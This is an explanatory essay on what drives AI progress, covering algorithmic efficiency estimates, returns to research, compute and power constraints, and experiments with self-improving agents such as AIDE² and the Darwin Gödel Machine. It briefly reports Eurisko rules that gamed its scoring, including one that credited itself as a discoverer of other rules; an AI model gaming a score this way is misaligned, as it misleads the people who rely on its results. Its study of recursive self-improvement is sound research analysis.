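Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 90 units of compute, and a year later another laboratory matches that model with 30. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If the second laboratory uses 450 units, five times the original budget, its model should be about as good as one trained with 1,350 units using the old methods. Researchers call those 1,350 units the model's effective compute. Effective compute has grown 15-fold, with hardware contributing a factor of five and efficiency a factor of three.

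Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. Hardware's share is ln 5 / ln 15, or 59%. The table shows its share at other rates of efficiency growth, with training compute still growing five-fold a year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from hardware | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% | 30% |
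| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% | 53% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% | 59% |

The even split that Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation corresponds to efficiency growth of five-fold a year.

Well-matched pairs of models are rare, so researchers usually collect the release date, training compute and benchmark scores of many models. They use a scaling law, a formula for how ability rises with compute, to estimate how much the scores should have improved from extra compute alone, and credit the rest to better methods. Economists measure productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that more capital and labour can't explain, which they call the Solow residual. In AI, the residual also includes the effects of anything the researcher has left out or measured badly, such as better data, wrong guesses about a rival's training budget, and companies tuning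 models to do well on the benchmark.

The resulting estimates vary a lot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, compares them. In two of them, efficiency grows about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues got sixfold in 2025 with their main method, and tenfold and twentyfold with two others. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, in a remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

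The estimates of three and ten differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The lower estimates mostly cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's guess also includes later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers, for which there is too little public data to calculate a trend.

The statistics are also fragile. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become more than 200 million times as efficient in a year, which is implausible. Ho's statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, pointed out that this is false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate. Ho calls this "potentially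 quite a devastating rebuttal".

The highest estimates, such as the one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls. Catching up can take far less compute than leading. One method is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But the teacher has to be trained first, so such savings do little for a company trying to build a model better than any that exists. Distillation can't fully explain the high estimates, though, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find very fast progress.

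### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms make up most of the residual. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods had become ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two networks don't look that different.

Better data could explain some of the difference. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) notes that Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of about $1 billion, apparently mostly from labelling data for big AI companies. Developers have also moved from raw web text to carefully filtered text and text generated by other models. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on labelled data is growing three- to four-fold a year. If so, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from companies buying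 more data, much as they buy more chips.

The other explanation is that some algorithms help more when a developer has more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replacing its modern components with older versions one at a time. For each change, they measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a two-fold difference, and all of them together made less than a ten-fold difference. Yet Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024, from published models, that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

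Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, over a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the move to transformers. A better way of dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text adds another 3.7-fold, and the smaller improvements add 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to roughly 3,400-fold, which is much closer to 22,000 than the total from the small-scale experiments alone. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

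The measured rate of efficiency growth therefore depends on the baseline. Consider a hypothetical company that invents nothing new and builds the same design every year, only larger. The design is a transformer with "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each word. The company's efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the advantage of transformers increases with size, but it would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

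If compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too, and only new inventions would raise efficiency. Researchers might also overlook the next big invention, because its advantage could be small, or even negative, in the small experiments they could run. The effect is already visible in small training runs. For runs of about 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain they attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in performance about every two years.

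The case for scale dependence relies on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the conclusions concern budgets about 100,000 times larger. Nobody has spent years learning how to train large LSTMs well, so the true gap at that size could be smaller. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. Ho wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more naturally than scale does. Some dependence on scale seems well supported, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain.

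Cunningham and colleagues' reply that researchers found large-scale algorithms because they expected more chips also has some merit. A company has no reason to look for methods it will never have the chips to test, and university groups with few chips already concentrate on small training runs. A follow-up by Gundlach, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. That rate may understate what the leading companies could do on a fixed stock of chips, because fixed-size training has not been their priority, but it is still well below the three-fold figure that many forecasts use. If compute growth produced part of the measured gains, the return to research effort is lower than it looks.

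### Steady growth or acceleration

Exponential growth in the stock of chips does not by itself make progress accelerate. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, five-fold annual growth in training compute adds about ten ECI points every year, indefinitely. For hardware to add more points each year than the last, compute would have to grow by a larger factor each year. Growth in chip supply has instead slowed since 2023. If growth in training compute slowed to the 2.5-fold annual growth of chip sales, the yearly gain from hardware would fall to about six points.

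Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) nonetheless reports faster progress since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024 on three of four measures, each drawn from a different set of tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored higher from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

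Compute was part of this change. Companies were letting models do more computation per answer and putting more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. All of this happened within a few months, so Epoch AI cannot separate the effects. Most likely, a new method created a profitable new use for chips that companies were already buying. Hardware made the speed-up possible, but the same chips a few years earlier, without the method, would probably not have produced it.

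Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later scores best across the three measures. This resembles the single speed-up in the table of growth patterns more than self-sustaining acceleration. However, several curves that keep getting steeper fit individual measures almost as well, so the data do not establish which pattern is correct.

### When revenue buys the chips

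Hardware could drive an acceleration if AI paid for its own expansion. Better models bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to produce better models. Parts of this loop are clearly happening already. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and has been growing four-fold a year. OpenAI's spending has been growing three-fold a year.

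The loop is less direct than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors fund more of AI companies' spending than customers do, so money can arrive before revenue and can stop while models are still improving. Some extra spending also goes to higher prices rather than more chips. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because buyers were competing for a limited supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

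The leading companies have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the running total at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

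The chip industry would then need much more money. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Their spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so capacity slightly more than doubles annually. Sustaining four-fold annual growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. That investment is already approaching 1% of the world's economic output, and three doublings would take it to about 8%. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth first.

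Money does not yet seem to be the main limit on AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), using Anthropic as a test case, argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

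Electricity is also a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. Better chips ease the problem somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record power capacity has doubled every ten months.

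Many communities also oppose new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is only about a ninth of what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Delays could still weaken the loop, since a company that can't serve more customers earns less to spend on the next round of chips.

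None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. If companies bought the same number of chips every year, their total stock would still double in the second year, grow by half in the third and by a third in the fourth, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

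## What past research effort has bought

If chips become harder to get, AI progress will depend more on what researchers can achieve with the chips they have. In the growth models, this is the return to research, r. Progress in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if r is above 1. The simplest way to estimate r is to compare the growth rates of a field's efficiency and its research staff. If efficiency doubles every year and staff doubles every two years, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of staff, so r is 2. Historical estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

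### Chips and the American economy

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms, and everywhere they looked, effort was rising while each researcher produced less. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A review by Clancy, also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement about what such data show but intense debate about how to interpret them.

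Research can still have a high return as it gets harder. Chip density has doubled roughly every two years, so it doubled some twenty times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, a return of about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses research spending instead and estimates returns of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both may be too high.

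The American economy as a whole looks much worse. The output is productivity, measured as the Solow residual described earlier. The input is spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated workers, which roughly estimates the number of researchers. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, which means research effort has to grow almost nine-fold each time productivity doubles.

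Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same data with a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations, and got about 0.25. They also found that productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, the 66 yearly observations are worth only about three independent ones for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The data can't rule out that research effort, as measured here, had no effect on productivity. It seems much more plausible that this measure misses much of the research that mattered than that research did nothing.

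### Chess and other software

Software is a closer comparison with AI, and the best record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change before adopting it, so Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the input. They measured output by converting the gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains. From 255 data points, they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be above 1.

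Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different r of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. That method attributes to the growth in testing even the gains that Stockfish would have made for a while with a constant number of tests. It works only when effort and efficiency have both settled into steady exponential growth, or when extra effort strongly raises the pace of progress.

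In this case the statistical evidence that the input matters is decent (p = 0.004), though causation could run partly the other way, since developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. The input also consists of experiments rather than people, so the record is little help in predicting what would happen if a company added a great many AI researchers without adding chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess the most weight because the chess data are the best, and treats the result as weak evidence against a runaway loop.

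Erdil and colleagues had much less data on four other fields, where they measured research input by the number of people who published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
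| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but each rests on a single observation, the average growth of efficiency over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues started from a very broad guess, with a 90% range of 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it with that observation. A single observation can't show whether the growth formula fits the field. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, but its output figure is one of the crudest. That figure combines a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

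### From computer vision to language models

Forethought starts its estimate for AI from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adds a rough comparison for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms on large problems has improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, which Forethought advises readers to treat with great caution.

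It then makes much the same adjustments as Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Forethought guesses that improvements after the main training run and gains in ability could each double r, which gives a range of 1 to 4. Holding chips fixed lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill revisited the question in 2025, using counts of published papers and covering language models as well as computer vision and reinforcement learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives their central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields. It also calculates that if r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise ten-fold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

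Ho and Whitfill also tried an approach that doesn't rely on papers. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about three-fold. They weighted compute at two-thirds of research effort because it is roughly that share of research spending. By this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r just under 1.

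That return assumes that staff and chips grow together. If chips are fixed and the Cobb-Douglas formula holds, AI workers can increase only the labour part of research effort, so the return that matters for the loop is a third as large. The same correction also brings all the estimates from paper counts below 1. Even with the equal weights on labour and chips in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 1.9 becomes 0.95. The historical case for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips therefore depends heavily on gains that efficiency figures leave out, and Forethought has little more than informed guesses about the size of those gains.

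### Why the ranges are so wide

Counts of people and papers are a poor measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. These drew heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. A count of OpenAI's staff also leaves out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Research in the wider field has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies, so a broader count would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. If the true input behind OpenAI's progress had only doubled each year, r would be about 1.6 instead of just under 1. Narrow counts are especially misleading in young fields, where the number of specialists grows fast because it starts from almost nothing.

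Chips and staff also both grew every year, so the historical record can't show how much each contributed to progress, and an estimate that counts only staff credits them with the chips' contribution too. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

Estimates of efficiency are also uncertain for image recognition, where two reasonable measures of progress put r on opposite sides of the threshold. The estimate of 1.4 assumes that training efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If the number of researchers grew equally fast in both cases, the slower rate would reduce r to about 0.8.

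These estimates also don't quite measure the right thing. More AI researchers can run on the same chips if the model takes less computation to run, but the computer vision estimate concerns training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much experience a system needs. More efficient training can lead to more or better AI workers, but not necessarily in the same proportion.

Even a perfect estimate for the past could be wrong for the future. Tadepalli points out that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Forecasters are also applying a growth formula developed for economies where research effort rises by a few percent a year to a case where it might rise a thousand-fold within a few years.

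### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They relied on buyers' reactions to prices, which show what buyers can do without. If a household spends a growing share of its food budget on rice while rice gets cheaper relative to other food, it is probably replacing other food with rice. If the share grows while rice gets relatively more expensive, the household probably can't do without it.

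The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly AI companies' ratio of compute to staff responds when wages rise relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in relative wages raises the ratio by 2%. Plentiful AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually set a ceiling, as in the earlier example, where ρ was −0.2 and the elasticity was therefore 0.83.

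Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates for chips. They then analysed the data in two ways:

| What researchers need besides staff | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
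|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
| Experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 | Labour can't replace experiments |

The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

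The results differ because the two versions use different prices. In both, wages made up a falling share of research spending. The first version uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the companies appear to have replaced labor with computation as it became cheaper, like the household that switches to cheap rice. The second uses the price of a near-full-size experiment, which rose relative to wages because the leading models grew so quickly. In that version, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they had no substitute for it.

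The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same estimates. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed. The assumption also makes the second version fit almost automatically, since that version controls for training compute and research compute is set as a fixed fraction of it. The fit explains 98% of the variation.

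Whitfill and Wu tried several other versions, including one that left out 2024, when AI may have begun to help with the research, and one that used only DeepMind, which had the best wage data. The gap between the two approaches remained. However, changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is in the range where compute sets a ceiling. The case for easy substitution is therefore weaker than it would appear from the 2.58 estimate alone.

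Much depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of many new designs will perform best at that scale. The comparison of transformers with older networks also suggests that some advantages are small until training runs get large. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, they think software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading training runs.

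### Looking for a bend in the trend

Another approach ignores the inputs and checks whether AI's abilities have started to improve faster. In the April 2026 test described earlier, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This is better than asking which curve fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

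Epoch AI got the same broad result when it changed which models it included, for instance by using only the main numbered releases of three large companies. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, was the only measure without a speed-up. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change there.

A bend like this shows that the pace changed but not why. The growth formula produces the same bend whether progress speeds up because a company hires more people, buys more chips, makes a lucky discovery or gets more help from AI.

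AI assistance probably does not explain most of this bend, which began with the reasoning models of 2024. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI still wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025.

A trend with no bend would be equally hard to interpret. If ideas get harder to find and AI helps just enough to compensate, the trend stays straight even though AI contributes more every year. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much labour and compute went into each period's progress, and the companies hold most of that information.

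### Experiments that could measure the return

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the historical data, because a team would no longer get more chips for having better ideas or for working in a more successful year. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human staff, or to survey research managers. A survey would collect only opinions, but from people with experience of deciding such budgets. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

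Such a trial would have to use very unequal amounts of labour and compute. An experimenter can't give a team a thousand times as many human colleagues, but can take away nearly all of its chips. In both formulas for research effort, doubling labour and compute together doubles effort, so a team with a thousandth of its usual compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as one with a thousand times the labour. The table applies the two formulas from the growth models, with equal weights, to a team whose staff stays the same.

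| Compute reduced to | Effort left, Cobb-Douglas | Effort left, CES with ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 32% | 28% |
| A hundredth | 10% | 6% |
| A thousandth | 3% | 1% |

A ten-fold cut would hardly distinguish the formulas, since luck alone could easily make one team's results 15% better than another's. A hundred-fold or thousand-fold cut would make the difference large enough to look for, but the test would still need many teams, because a few lucky discoveries can account for much of the progress in any one trial.

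Ho and Whitfill suggest two further kinds of experiment. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, by controlling the data and algorithms used in each training run. If most of it comes from data, a large supply of AI researchers might help less than past progress suggests. The other would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few organisations could run the full test, since it eventually requires a training run as large as those used for the leading models.

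A short trial would not measure all of r. Comparing teams of different sizes over a few months can show how much extra effort speeds up research and how well labour replaces compute, but not how quickly ideas get harder to find, which appears only as the field advances. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same kind of work through several doublings of efficiency, with a record of the labour and compute used for each.

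AI companies could start keeping such a record now. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish figures such as how they divide their research spending, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report much the same figures. These figures would replace counts of published papers with the inputs the companies actually used, though they would lack the advantages of random assignment.

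## Experiments with systems that improve how AI learns

Until companies publish figures on AI improving AI, experiments offer the most direct evidence about it. In nearly all of them, an inner system learns something or solves problems, and an outer loop changes that system, for example by adjusting its learning algorithm or rewriting its code. The loop keeps or discards each change based on a score.

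The delivery network can serve as the inner system. Suppose an outer loop tries different step sizes on the two-kilometre delivery and keeps whichever brings the weight closest to 3 after one correction. It will settle on 0.25, which takes the weight from 1 to exactly 3, and further searching cannot improve on that. On three-kilometre deliveries, however, the same step size overshoots so far that each correction makes the error a quarter larger.

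Real experiments can run into both problems, so their total gain matters less than whether later rounds gained more than earlier ones and whether the outer loop itself got better at finding improvements. If the outer loop stayed the same, the experiment was an ordinary search, which usually slows down as the good improvements run out.

### From Eurisko to learned optimisers

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from around 1980, used rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules. This meant that the program could, in principle, also improve the way it made improvements. With Lenat guiding it, Eurisko designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982. But Lenat had to watch for rules that exploited the scoring system. One rule got a high score just by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other useful rules.

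Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. To guard against bad changes, it must first prove that a rewrite will bring more expected reward than making no change. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such proofs are generally impractical. Later systems therefore test their changes instead.

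In AutoML-Zero (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started with empty programs and let an evolutionary search add, remove and alter basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. The demonstration was impressive, but the methods the search found were decades old, and the evolutionary procedure itself did not change.

VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues released in 2022, is a neural network that updates the weights of other networks during training. Training VeLO itself took the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for about 4,000 months. In its developers' tests, it often beat carefully tuned conventional methods without any tuning. When Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in 2023, they found that it did need tuning and was not consistently faster or better than its competitors. A learned algorithm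 can do well on problems like those it was trained on and lose its advantage elsewhere, so experiments that test learned algorithms on unfamiliar problems deserve more weight.

### A learning rule that machines discovered

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, conducted at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a rule determines how a system's behaviour and predictions change after it sees the results of its actions. People had always designed the best rules by hand. Oh and colleagues instead trained a population of game-playing systems in many environments and adjusted the rule so that systems learning with it would do better.

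Oh and colleagues called the first version Disco57, after the 57 Atari games on which they developed it. On a scale where a human tester scores 1, Disco57 averaged 13.86 over the middle half of the games, better than any rule designed by people. The search used these same games, so that result alone would be open to the objection about VeLO. But the rule also worked well on several sets of games that were not used to discover it, including NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. A later version, Disco103, was developed on a more varied set of environments and performed even better.

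This is an improvement in a learning algorithm in the strict sense, and probably the clearest one so far. However, the method that adjusted the rule did not itself improve. People designed that method, and nobody used the discovered rule to find its successor. Results got better with more environments and more computation, which suggests that laboratories can find better learning rules by using more chips. That would speed up progress as long as they kept adding chips, but finding one rule wouldn't reduce the computation needed to find the next.

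### Savings in training Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, the company's family of language models, to propose changes to code, and keeps those that score best in automatic tests. In 2025 it sped up a piece of Gemini's training code by 23% and found a job-scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists both among cases where agents improved on work that experts had already heavily optimised.

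A Gemini model did help to train its successors, but Google put the saving in Gemini's total training time at only 1%, because the code that AlphaEvolve sped up was a small part of training. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that this code accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the code's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

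### Agents that edit their own code

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding code that provides the model's instructions and tools and manages its memory. Because the harness is ordinary code, an agent that can program can rewrite its own harness without changing the model's weights.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison report that their agent raised its success rate on a sample of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench from 17% to 53%. Earlier systems had used one agent to improve another, but this agent improved itself. The researchers hoped that as it got better at programming, it would make better changes in later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, had a similar result, improving from 20% to 50%. It keeps an archive of all its past versions, so a version that looks unpromising at first can still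 become the ancestor of a good one.

These totals don't show whether the improvements compounded. Both systems began with bare harnesses, so there were many obvious things to add. Both also used bug-fixing as a proxy for the ability to improve an agent, but getting better at one may not mean getting better at the other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also wrote the rules for choosing which ancestor to modify, and the system couldn't change them.

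Later systems let agents change more of the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues describe HyperAgents, which lets an agent rewrite the routine that proposes the rewrites. Escher-Loop has one population of agents that solves problems and another that improves both the first population and itself. It rates the improvers by whether the agents they produce beat the others. The improvement routine is therefore no longer fixed, though people still have to supply the problems and the scoring method.

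### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE² is the most thoroughly tested of these systems. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that sells a research agent, wanted to know whether an agent could improve its own ability to do AI research. An inner agent received a fixed budget for each task and had to improve some code, for example by training a better model or writing a better program for a contest problem. An outer agent then read the results and rewrote the inner agent's harness. It kept a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions did better on test data the inner agent had never seen.

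In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Most of the changes were to how the agent searched and what it remembered. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one kept several approaches going and switched when progress stalled. The final agent also replaced the full history of its work with a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this made its instructions to the model about fifty times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for trying solutions.

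Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 proposals | After 85 proposals | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

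The gains were real and carried over to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. But the comparison with two years of human work is less impressive than it sounds. On programming contests, Weco's own agent did no better than the stripped-down agent the run started with, and on research code the final agent's lead is well within the margin of error.

The table also suggests that improvement did not accelerate in later rounds. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 47 proposals and two in the rest. The programming contest score rose by 177 points in the first part of the run and by 77 in the remainder. On the other three benchmarks, nearly all of the gain came by the 47th proposal. Of two further runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

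The outer loop didn't change during the run. Weco's own agent proposed all 99 rewrites, using a more expensive model than the inner agents had. In a separate "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues checked whether one of the discovered agents would be better at proposing rewrites. They had the agent from the 47th proposal improve itself for 50 steps in each of three runs. In three other runs, Weco's agent improved the same starting agent. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with Weco's. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

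The ignition test is the most relevant experiment in this literature because it directly tests whether an improved system is better at making further improvements. The results so far are inconclusive. More runs would settle the question, but Srikanth and colleagues considered them too expensive.

### Agents and the NanoGPT record

Another way to judge AI researchers is to give them a problem that people have already worked hard on. One such problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

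METR (2026) classified every record by how deep its idea was and where it came from. Techniques copied from elsewhere produced a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones a 3-fold gain, and new inventions only a 1.6-fold gain. But the most influential contribution was a new invention, a method for updating weights called Muon, which cut the time by 21% and was later used to train large commercial models such as Kimi K2.

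Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a human partner. METR judged all four shallow or moderate, and two of them saved only about 1% each. One system found that the training code was silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from four cases, especially since recent records by people look similar. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts came before the successes or how much the human partners contributed.

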